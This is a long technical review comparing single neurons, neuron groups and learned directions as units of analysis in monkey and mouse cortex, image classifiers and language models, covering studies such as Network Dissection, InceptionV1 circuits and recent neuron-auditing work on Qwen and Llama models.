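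If we train a decoder to detect a using only the two conditions in which b is present, the best boundary lies halfway between (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, h). The decoder therefore adds the first cell's activity to h times the third cell's and compares the sum with a cut-off of (1 + h²)/2. When a is present and b is absent, the sum is 1. At h = 0.5 the cut-off is 0.625, so the decoder correctly detects a, but at h = 2 the cut-off is 2.5 and the decoder misses it. Some mixing makes every split possible and still lets the decoder generalise, but too much makes its detection of a depend on b being present.

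Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, looked for this compromise in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four familiar pictures and had to release a button or keep holding it. A correct response earned a reward for only two of the pictures. After 50 to 70 trials, all the rules switched without warning. Nothing on the screen showed which set of rules, or context, was in force, but after seeing that the rule for one picture had changed, the monkeys did better than chance on the others.

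Four pictures in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two sets of four in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to the context, the reward and the correct action. Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 cells in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, and ran two tests on every split. In the ordinary test, they trained a linear decoder on some trials from all eight conditions and tested it on other trials from the same conditions. In the harder test, called cross-condition generalisation, they trained the decoder on some of the conditions and tested it on the rest.

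Just before a picture appeared, most of the 35 splits passed the ordinary test in all three areas. Few passed the harder one, where the best results were for the context and reward of the previous trial and, in the two prefrontal areas, its action. The activity therefore had more dimensions than a perfect square or cube would, but kept enough of that regular shape for these variables to generalise. Single cells did not have to specialise for this, because a linear decoder works just as well on a rotated square.

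The shape also changed within a trial. After the picture appeared, a decoder could still read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but a direction fitted on some conditions no longer generalised to the rest. The ordinary decoding test did not detect this.

Training can produce a direction that generalises. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, monkeys learned the same two contexts with two pairs of colours. At first, a cell's preference for a context with one pair did not predict its preference with the other (correlation −0.15). By the end of learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one pair worked on the other.

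### Do the cells fall into groups?

If cells with mixed responses fell into a few types, an investigator could still study one type at a time. *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (Hirokawa and colleagues, 2019) reports such types in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, a frontal area involved in valuing options. The rats did a task that combined judging a stimulus with weighing rewards. A clustering method that used no model of the decision sorted the cells into groups with distinct response profiles. Each profile matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence. Cells that send their output to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, mainly encoded the overall value of an option.

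Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They grouped cells once by the similarity of their responses and once by the variable that best explained each cell's responses, then measured how well the two groupings agreed.

Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, found few such groups in a much broader sample. They used recordings from 43 cortical regions in mice that were turning a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. They described each of 13,733 cells by its sensitivity to eight variables, including the side of the image, the choice, the outcome and licking. They kept the cells whose activity these variables predicted well enough and ran a clustering algorithm within each region.

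A clustering algorithm returns clusters even when the data contain no distinct groups. Posani and colleagues therefore generated artificial data with the same averages and correlations as the real data, and counted a region as clustered only if its cells grouped more tightly than the artificial ones. Only primary sensory areas met this criterion. Yet in every region, linear decoders performed nearly as well as possible across the many ways of splitting the conditions.

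(The title needs some care, because "high-dimensional" has more than one meaning, as The Transmitter points out in an essay on the subject. The number of dimensions over which the activity spreads rose from sensory to cognitive regions, while the share of splits that a decoder could read was high everywhere. *Nature* published the work in 2026 with "highly separable" in the title instead.)

The 43 regions included parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, so the type of area alone does not explain the disagreement. The choice of cells may explain some of it. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Liam Paninski, one of Posani's co-authors, says that studies with a single electrode can miss quieter cells that respond to many things. The tasks also differed. Hirokawa and colleagues' groups encoded variables such as confidence and value, which were not among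 the eight that Posani and colleagues used. Two groups that differ only in an unmeasured variable will look like one. The eight variables also explained only 16% of the variation in activity on average, so there may be a lot of structure that the analysis could not detect. Posani and colleagues have the stronger evidence about the cortex as a whole, but it does not rule out real groups in particular areas and tasks.

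Some conclusions hold whether each neuron is assumed to encode one variable or several. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, first assumed that each cell encodes just one decision variable, and found that different layers of mouse orbitofrontal cortex favour different variables. When they let cells encode several, the organisation of the layers looked the same.

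A group of neurons can also be real without having a fixed function. Life Science Network's *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* (2026) describes work led by Yuma Osako in which mice compared two tones. A cluster of prefrontal cells stored the first tone while the mouse waited for the second, then stored the planned action. The label "tone memory" would have been right for only part of each trial.

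Fixed directions have the same problem. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* that face-selective cells in monkeys change their tuning together within a single response, from detecting faces to telling them apart. A direction fitted to the early activity may therefore represent something different later in the response.

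### Short descriptions of visual cells

The case against single cells is weaker in visual areas. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short verbal description could capture what drives a cell. The study covered 438 cells from monkey V1 and 205 from V4, an area further along the visual pathway that responds to shapes, colours and textures. Each cell had a "digital twin", a neural network trained on the cell's recorded responses to predict its response to new images.

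The researchers ran 1.2 million photographs through each twin and picked the 15 with the highest predicted responses. A language model captioned these in detail and condensed the captions into one description, such as a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like shape. An image generator produced new pictures from the description alone, and the researchers shifted, scaled and rotated them to suit the cell.

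In both areas, 96.1% of the twins responded more strongly to the best new picture than to 95% of photographs. Random photographs, adjusted in the same way, had this effect on 8.8% of V4 cells and 8.1% of V1 cells. Descriptions of what suppresses a cell worked for 97.6% of the V4 cells tested but only 56.6% of those in V1, where the relevant detail may be too fine to describe in words.

So most of these cells have a describable preference, at least in the twins, but nobody showed the new pictures to the monkeys. The test also covers only the extremes of each cell's range. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the neurons of language models also look easiest to interpret at the extremes. An investigator can't learn what a moderate response means from a description of the best pictures, and a decoder also depends on moderate responses.

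The results are also compatible with mixed selectivity. Many of the V4 descriptions combine shape, colour and texture, so a cell can respond to a mix of features and still have a short description. A prefrontal cell whose preferred object depends on the task is harder to describe briefly, and Lad and colleagues did not test any.

### Decoding a variable and showing that the brain uses it

When most splits of the conditions are decodable, successful decoding is weak evidence that the brain uses a variable. Bernardi and colleagues showed this with a small artificial network. They trained it on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether a digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Linear decoders could then read from its last hidden layer, with high accuracy, all 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four. These included splits the network had not been trained to make,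 such as 1, 4, 6 and 7 against 2, 3, 5 and 8. Only the decoders for the two trained splits generalised to digits that the researchers had left out of the decoders' training.

Generalisation is therefore a better guide than decoding, but it still only describes activity. Bernardi and colleagues linked it to behaviour by comparing correct trials with errors. In all three areas, generalisation for context was significantly lower before errors, while ordinary decoding was not significantly lower. These results don't show that the monkeys' errors depended on one and not the other. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, generalisation fell by 0.069 and decoding by 0.063, and the main difference was that the decoding estimate was about three times as noisy.

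*Frontal Eye Field Leads a Distributed Oculomotor Circuit for Abstract Categorical Decisions* (Zhu, Shirhatti and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence, from an intervention. The researchers recorded from three areas while monkeys sorted moving patterns into categories. Category signals appeared first in the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps to control eye movements. When the researchers temporarily inactivated it, the monkeys became worse at the task. This shows that the area matters for categorising, but inactivation silences all of its activity. To show that the monkey uses a particular direction, an experimenter would have to change activity along that direction and leave the rest unchanged. The optogenetic experiments in mice came closer, since they activated chosen cells, but they did not isolate a direction either.

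The prefrontal results mostly count against single cells as the unit of analysis. A cell may show no average preference for a variable that the population still carries, and a description of one cell may leave out the combination in which that cell matters. Functional groups work somewhat better, provided that investigators let cells belong to more than one group and do not assume that a group always stores the same thing. Directions describe these populations best. They are useful because a rich population allows so many of them, but this also makes it easy to find directions that the animal never uses.

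### Mixed selectivity and polysemantic neurons

Like a polysemantic neuron in a language model, a prefrontal cell with mixed selectivity responds to several things. In both cases, an investigator may read a variable more cleanly from a direction than from any one unit, but the reasons for the mixing can be quite different.

Superposition explains polysemantic neurons by a shortage of neurons relative to features. Rigotti and colleagues recorded 237 cells in a task with three variables, so there was no shortage within that task. The variables were also present together on every trial, which is when superposition causes the most interference, but a cell that codes ab is useful only if a and b sometimes occur together. Fusi and colleagues' argument about running out of cells is closer to superposition, because it concerns many tasks that share cells at different times.

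"Mixed" and "polysemantic" also have different criteria. Researchers call a cell mixed if it responds to a combination of the variables in their experiment, and those variables may be closely related. They call a neuron polysemantic if the things it responds to seem unrelated. A neuron that fires only for requests that are both medical and urgent would be mixed but not polysemantic, because it has a single, sensible meaning.

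An MLP layer can form such combinations. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, which is the product ab. Later layers can then read "exactly one" along a single direction, even if no direction before the MLP layer carried it. If a linear probe fails before a layer and succeeds after it, that layer may therefore compute the combination, though the model need not use the result.

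An auditor can check which kind of mixing a neuron shows by testing it on four sets of prompts, with neither property, each property alone, and both. Call its average activations r₀₀, r₁₀, r₀₁ and r₁₁. If the responses merely add up, then

r₁₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₁ + r₀₀ = 0

A neuron that codes ab gives 1. The threshold in ReLU can produce a nonzero result by itself, so a nonzero result does not prove that the combination matters. To test whether it does, the auditor has to ablate the neuron and see whether the model's behaviour changes mainly on the prompts that contain both properties.

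## Single neurons and random directions in image networks

In Bernardi and colleagues' digit network, linear decoders could read many distinctions that training had not required. If so many directions carry information, a neuron may be just one direction among many, and investigators may have no special reason to study it. Researchers have argued about this since 2013 using image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. Most of these networks are convolutional, meaning each neuron applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image and so has a map of activations, one for each position.

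### A control with random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared single neurons with random directions. They picked the images that most strongly activated a neuron, then drew a list of random weights w and picked the images with the highest w · a, where a is the list of neuron activations. Judged by eye, the images picked with random weights shared a theme as often as those picked with a neuron, so a shared theme may not set a neuron apart from other directions. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations and not in individual neurons.

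Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement by eye with a count. They gathered images in which people had marked the regions that show a concept, such as "cat", "leg" or "black", with 1,197 concepts in all. For each neuron they set a cut-off that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They then compared the regions above the cut-off with the regions people had marked, using a score called intersection over union:

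IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one of them

If the neuron and the concept each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector if it scores above 0.04. This cut-off is low, since 8 shared pixels would be enough in this example (8/192), but they report that the networks ranked in the same order at other cut-offs.

They applied the test to AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise scenes. They counted how many different concepts the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer detected, applied a random rotation Q to the activations, and counted again along the 256 new axes. The count fell by 80%, and by less for smaller rotations. The rotation removed no information, since the later layers can undo it with Qᵀ. A longer paper on the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network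 Dissection* (2017), adds that for most concepts the best neuron matched people's labels more closely than the best rotated axis did.

The two tests disagree mainly because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images that activated each direction most strongly. Suppose one neuron responds to dogs and another to wheels, each with activations up to 10, and a random direction gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Dogs produce readings up to 8 and wheels up to 6. The top images all show dogs, so the direction looks like a dog detector, although it also responds strongly to wheels. Bau and colleagues' cut-off includes many more positions, so this mixing lowers the score. They also counted distinct concepts, so 256 directions that all pick out dogs would add only one to the total.

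Their result is the better evidence, and it shows that AlexNet's neuron axes are special. But random directions are a weak baseline, because an auditor who uses directions will choose or learn them, and well-chosen directions could still outperform neurons.

### Photographs and synthesised images

How readable a neuron seems also depends on which pictures people see. Bau and colleagues showed raters photographs with the most active patches highlighted. For 194 of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the raters agreed with a description that other people had written. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) instead used images synthesised by adjusting the pixels until the neuron was as active as possible. People consistently recognised a familiar object in these images for fewer than 5% of neurons in the same layer.

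The two figures are not directly comparable, because raters in the first study could also accept textures and colours. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) cites a more direct comparison by Borowski and colleagues, in which photographs helped people predict a neuron's responses more than synthesised images did. Early researchers may have found some neurons unreadable only because the pictures they used were misleading.

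### The car feature in InceptionV1

The best-known example of superposition comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, traced its neurons and connections by hand and found a neuron that detects cars by combining evidence of windows and wheels. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that looked like dog detectors. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published the circuit in 2020.

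A small example shows how they thought the network could store "car" without using a neuron for it. Suppose there are four dog neurons, each with activation 1 for its own kind of dog, and a car adds 0.5 to all four. A later neuron that sums them receives 2 for a car and 1 for a dog, so a cut-off at 1.5 separates the two. Two different dogs in one picture would also give 2, so the scheme works only if such pictures are rare. The network counts as storing "car" this way only if some later neuron has the weights to read it out.

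Cammarata, now at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, withdrew this interpretation in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he reports that no later neuron reads the combination. More of his analysis appears in the Chinese outlet Leiphone, where *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) reports that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, such as a car seen from the front. Later circuits for cars and for dogs can both use this property, along with other evidence. The synthesised images had shown dogs because the training data contain far more dogs than cars, which biases the algorithm towards pictures of dogs.

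Cammarata similarly reinterprets a second famous example, an InceptionV1 neuron that became a textbook case of a polysemantic neuron because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) describes his finding that the neuron responds to a sharp V shape that opens outward. Fox faces and some flames also activate it, while rounded shapes suppress it. The flames matter most because they fit the new description but neither of the old labels.

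The new account of the car feature removes an example of superposition, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. Cammarata says he knows of no second published circuit of the right kind, which is a fair complaint about how heavily people have relied on one case. Showing that nothing uses a combination is harder than showing that something does, because many later neurons could each use a little of it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the whole essay little more than a hunch.

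### Retrained networks and recursive generalization

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret when researchers first studied them. Cammarata blames the architecture. He trained a network of the same size on the same data, but with newer design features, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer to be easily interpretable. Better pictures can't explain the whole improvement, because the deep layers were still hard to interpret when he retrained the original architecture. DeepTech深科技 identifies the new design as ConvNeXt, whose residual connections serve the same role as the residual stream in a transformer.

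He also varied the size of the new network over a 300-fold range. The neurons became coarser in smaller networks, so a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition were at work, the smaller networks should instead have packed unrelated things into the same neurons.

In a harsher test, he cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He reports that all ten were readable. One covered curves and rings that ten neurons had previously divided by angle, and two covered circles. This test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because superposition appeared in the toy networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues only when features were rare, and curves appear in nearly every photograph. One would expect the network to merge them either way. The coarse car neurons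 are stronger evidence, since most photographs contain no car.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new responses from its existing ones. His clearest example is a neuron in a language model that at first responded to the letters "iy" and later also to "diy", which contains them. Eventually it also responded to "do it yourself", which has the same meaning as "diy" but does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic and might conclude that the network had combined the two arbitrarily.

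Recursive generalization and superposition make different predictions about a neuron that responds to two different things. Under superposition, the two only need to be unlikely to interfere with each other, so we learn little about either from their pairing. If the neuron developed through recursive generalization, there should be an intermediate case that links the two, and the neuron should have learned to respond to it after the first and before the second. An investigator can check the order by testing copies of the model saved during training.

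Without that check, the idea explains too much. 高 illustrates it with an imagined neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things and to round ones, then to dogs in flower fields, and ends up at broccoli. With enough steps, almost any two things can be connected after the fact. Cammarata says that he has now watched neurons grow during training and that the pattern holds wherever he has looked. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what he counts as one thing. (He makes similar claims about language models, with slightly lower figures.)

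Whether the things a neuron responds to are related affects what an auditor does next more than it affects the amount of work. A neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" still needs three entries in its description. But if the entries are related, each one suggests where to look for the next, and the auditor doesn't need to train a second network to separate them.

### Directions chosen from the data

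Nobody in this debate proposes auditing a network with random directions. Dey, Taylor and colleagues looked for useful ones in the first two layers of InceptionV1 in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020). They ran a million photographs through the network, recorded the activations at one random position in each, and analysed them with standard methods, including principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. ICA looks for directions with statistically independent readings and does not require them to be perpendicular.

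Dey and colleagues first tried these methods on 28 artificial edge detectors that differed in angle, the stripe spacing they responded to most strongly, and whether dark came before light. ICA recovered all three properties, while PCA missed the angle. They then looked for seven properties in InceptionV1, including these three and contrasts such as green against red. ICA found all seven in both layers, while PCA missed two in the first layer and one in the second.

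The researchers interpreted the directions by eye, knowing what they hoped to find, and took the seven properties from an earlier study of the layer's individual neurons. So the result shows that a direction can summarise a group of neurons, but not that the individual neurons were uninterpretable. For example, one neuron detects edges at 30 degrees and another at 60, while a direction across both tracks how the angle changes.

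*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) gives stronger evidence for directions. It used an automated interpretability score and found directions in convolutional networks that were easier to interpret than single neurons. In both artificial networks and biological recordings, combinations of a few neurons also gave clearer features than the same neurons did separately, which supports small neuron groups as much as it supports directions.

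Evidence from InceptionV1 conflicts. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on the network's early layers found additional curve detectors and split some polysemantic neurons into clearer parts. According to 高, Cammarata found that SAE features responded to several times as wide a range of inputs as the original neurons did. Both findings can be true, because an SAE may find some real features that the neurons lack even if many of its other features are worse than neurons.

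Colin and colleagues compared neurons with learned directions in an experiment with 481 people. On each trial, a participant saw nine photographs that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that did not, then chose which of two new photographs belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers tested 80 neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and one learned direction for each neuron. To find each direction, they took the 300 images that activated the neuron most, broke the whole layer's activations on those images into ten directions with no negative weights, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

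| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the first experiment, people could sometimes choose correctly without seeing the pattern, for instance by noticing that one set contained monkeys and the other didn't. The second and third experiments reduced this problem by matching the categories of the two sets. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, the scores in the second experiment imply that they recognised it on 52% of trials for neurons and 70% for directions. The network's decisions depended on the learned directions at least as much as on the neurons.

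This is the best evidence for directions in image networks, but the setup favours them in two ways. The researchers fitted ten directions to each neuron's top images and kept one, but they used the neuron unchanged. The task also favours narrow units. If a neuron detects V shapes, its top images may show cats, cars and flames, and participants may see no pattern in them. A direction that picks out only the cats would score better, even if later neurons use the V shape. Colin and colleagues measured whether people can see what a unit's top images have in common, not whether the network computes with that unit.

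### Which architectures Cammarata's explanation covers

Cammarata could object that these experiments used old networks. The objection holds for AlexNet, VGG16 and the original InceptionV1, which have no residual connections, but it is weaker for ResNet50, which introduced them on a large scale. People found ResNet50's neurons no easier to recognise than VGG16's, and its learned directions were spread over more neurons. In an early version of their paper, Colin and colleagues took this spread to mean that ResNet50 has more superposition. In the abstract of the published version, they describe the representations more cautiously as "potentially more superposed".

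So residual connections alone do not seem to make neurons as readable as learned directions. ConvNeXt differs from ResNet50 in several other ways, one of which may matter more. Colin and colleagues did not test a ConvNeXt, and Cammarata's percentages do not come from their task, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other.

In both networks that Colin and colleagues tested, people found deep neurons no harder to recognise than early ones. They should have found them harder if older architectures produce muddled deep layers. The learned directions became easier to recognise with depth, which widened the gap between them and the neurons. This fits the view that deep layers contain clear features that do not line up with the neurons. Running the same task on InceptionV1 and on Cammarata's retrained network, with directions learned from each, would settle more.

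### When a direction changes its meaning

Directions have a problem of their own. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that a direction's effect on later layers can depend on how strongly it is active. Let s be that strength, and suppose two later neurons feed the scores for two categories:

score for A = ReLU(s)

score for B = 3 × ReLU(s − 2)

At s = 1 the scores are 1 and 0, so the direction favours A, but at s = 4 they are 4 and 6, so it favours B. In a network without nonlinear functions or constant terms, both scores would grow in proportion to s and the same category would always score higher. Something similar happens in real networks. When the researchers scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

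The change comes from the second neuron, which switches on at s = 2. In the space of activations, a flat boundary separates the region where a ReLU neuron is off from the region where it is on. Together, the boundaries of all the neurons cut the space into many flat-sided regions called polytopes. No neuron switches on or off inside a polytope, so the later layers act there as a single linear function (plus a constant), and a direction has the same effect throughout. Its effect can change across a boundary. The paper therefore proposes groups of neighbouring polytopes as the unit of analysis.

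The experiments support this only in part. As the researchers predicted, boundaries were denser between images of different categories than between images of the same category, but the difference was small. They also expected dense boundaries wherever scaling activations changed the category, but scaling them up often changed it in regions with few boundaries. Directions found by the same kind of factorisation that Colin and colleagues used were largely consistent in meaning, both in InceptionV1 and in the language model GPT-2. Polytopes are also hard to work with, because a layer with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, and the researchers had no way to break an activation into parts that an investigator could study separately.

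The argument is more useful as a warning about directions than as a replacement for them. A direction can have a stable meaning at the strengths that occur on ordinary inputs and a different meaning at greater strengths. Normalization reduces this problem in transformers because it rescales the residual stream before each layer processes it. But steering with a large vector makes one direction much stronger than the rest, and this still changes which neurons switch on. An auditor who labels a direction from ordinary text and then steers with it should therefore try several strengths and check that the weaker ones change the behaviour in the way the label predicts.

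## Reading the neurons of language models one at a time

Researchers had stronger reasons to give up on single neurons in language models than in image classifiers. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of a one-layer language model on a 14-point rubric. The median neuron scored 0, which according to Cammarata means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, an automated study that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

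In the OpenAI study, a language model wrote an explanation of each neuron and then used it to predict the neuron's activation token by token. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half the variance in activation for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The low scores fitted the view, already held by many researchers, that most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. OpenAI's *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes neurons this way and proposes training new models with far fewer connections.

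Explaining half the variance is a demanding standard for a neuron that rarely activates strongly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in 1,000, always for the same clear reason, and small random activations with a variance of 1 on all other tokens. The strong activations add only about 0.1 to the total variance (10² × 0.001). An explanation that perfectly predicts the strong activations but not the small ones captures about 9% of the variance, so the neuron fails. Whether it should fail depends on how much the model uses the small activations.

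### Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata gives a far higher share of readable neurons. He estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, do one main job, though many also do minor, closely related ones. About 7% do two connected jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so each gated neuron has two. Shabalin and Piotrowski count the same units.

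He calls the audit preliminary and warns against relying on the exact number, which depends on what counts as one thing and, above all, on how weak an activation the auditor still counts. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Errors in the tools can also make a neuron look worse than it is. One tool considered only the preceding text, so it listed unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, which was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

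Better models and tools therefore don't fully explain the rise from 1.7% to 90%. The OpenAI study measured how well an explanation predicted a neuron's activations, while Cammarata counts how many functions a neuron has. His count also allows for offshoots, and someone who believes in recursive generalization will more easily see a distant response as an offshoot.

A method designed to separate a neuron's meanings finds more of them. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks each neuron's explanation into conditions that can each be false on their own, then clusters the conditions by meaning. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, one version of the method found about five clusters per neuron. This shows that the count depends heavily on the method. It doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one main job, because clustering algorithms return clusters even where no distinct groups exist, a problem Posani and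 colleagues also had to allow for in the cortex.

### Switching off the weakest activations

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which has measurements to go with the essay by Cammarata, who is also one of the paper's five authors. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The Qwen model also has a shared expert that processes every token.

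In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token, which left 320 of 4,096 neurons active in each layer. Loss rose by 2.9%, so most neurons contribute little on any given token. The 320 differ from token to token, so the rest could not be permanently removed from the model.

If the loss started at 2, a rise of 2.9% means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 6% less probability. But a small average rise can include much larger rises in the cases that matter most in an audit. Suppose a hidden behaviour affects one token in 10,000 and depends entirely on weak activations. If zeroing them raises the loss on that token from 2 to 12, the average loss rises by only 0.001, or 0.05%.

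Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their effect on later layers when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons harder to interpret than learned directions once they included weaker activations, but this difficulty matters less for auditing if those activations have little effect on the model.

The researchers counted a neuron's functions by examining the circuit around it as well as the texts that activate it. They traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Two seemingly unrelated texts can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far more causal effect than the others. Some were truly polysemantic. A neuron's secondary modes can be rare, such as the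 tornado mode of one neuron for Colorado. An auditor can't ignore rare modes, because a planted behaviour could be one of them.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. In the detection test, a judge model received a description and a passage and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the passages were either ones that activated the neuron or random text.

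Random text makes the test fairly easy. A random passage is unlikely to mention ships, so the judge can recognise a Titanic neuron's passages even from a vague description. Passages about other ships would be a harder test. The 95% is also a poor guide to how well the judge would do in a search through ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. Among 100,000 passages, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and wrongly flags 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

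The simulation test is harder. A model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation at every token. The researchers then measure how far the predicted activations undo the damage from ablating the neuron:

damage that the simulated activations undo / most damage that a replacement could undo

The simulation recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablation. For example, if ablation causes 10 units of damage and at most 8 are recoverable, a simulation with this score recovers about 5.8. This is a better measure than variance because a wrong prediction lowers the description's score only if it affects the model's output. But the researchers ran the test only where activations were high, so it doesn't show whether the descriptions fit weak activations.

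Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Lad and colleagues ran a similar test by generating pictures for cells in monkey visual cortex. Success in either test shows that the description names something that strongly activates the unit, but other things might strongly activate it too.

### Random directions as a control

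Methods that search for tidy explanations may find them in any network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, cite evidence that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

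Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, for the same reason that Szegedy and colleagues ran their control on image networks. If random directions also tend to have one dominant mode, finding a dominant mode in a neuron is no evidence that the neuron is special.

There is good reason to expect a difference, because a random direction has some weight on all of the strongly active neurons, so its value on any token mixes many functions. But even a large difference would not show whether learned directions are better than single neurons. Bau and colleagues' rotation of AlexNet left the same question open.

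Researchers also need to test the random directions on the same tokens as the neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which tokens each expert receives, and if an expert receives only a few kinds of token, any direction inside it can look selective. inneratom-ai found evidence of this in two such models, where expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm, rather than the router, grouped the same tokens. The researchers have not yet checked the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

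### What a neuron writes

A neuron may look polysemantic because different inputs call for the same output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore examine its write vector as well as the texts that activate it. They use a tool called the J-lens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the measurement behind it: change the residual stream slightly at one layer, record how the final layer changes, and average the response over many prompts and positions. The result is a matrix J for that layer. A neuron with write vector v then has the scores

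token scores = UJv

where U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each possible next token. The tokens with the highest scores are those that the neuron promotes most on average.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An auditor who saw only the inputs might call the neuron polysemantic. An existing automated description of when it activates does not mention John. The sign of its activation also matters, because its gate is open only when the activation is negative, so it adds −v to the residual stream.

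In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons wrote two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The John neuron writes one concept but responds to unrelated inputs, so knowing that it writes "John" doesn't tell an auditor when it will do so. The J-lens also averages over prompts and expresses a neuron's effect in tokens, so it can miss effects that vary with context or that no single word describes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector", and an auditor has to understand both the contexts that activate the neuron and the vector it writes.

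They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the network. This makes it easier to compare neurons in a group that spans several layers.

Facts were spread over many neurons, so Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This finding is relevant to a disagreement about superposition. Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, praises parts of Cammarata's essay but doubts that neurons will be enough to understand language models. He argues that models seem to perform more independent computations, including looking up facts, than they have neurons, which would be impossible if each neuron had a single meaning.

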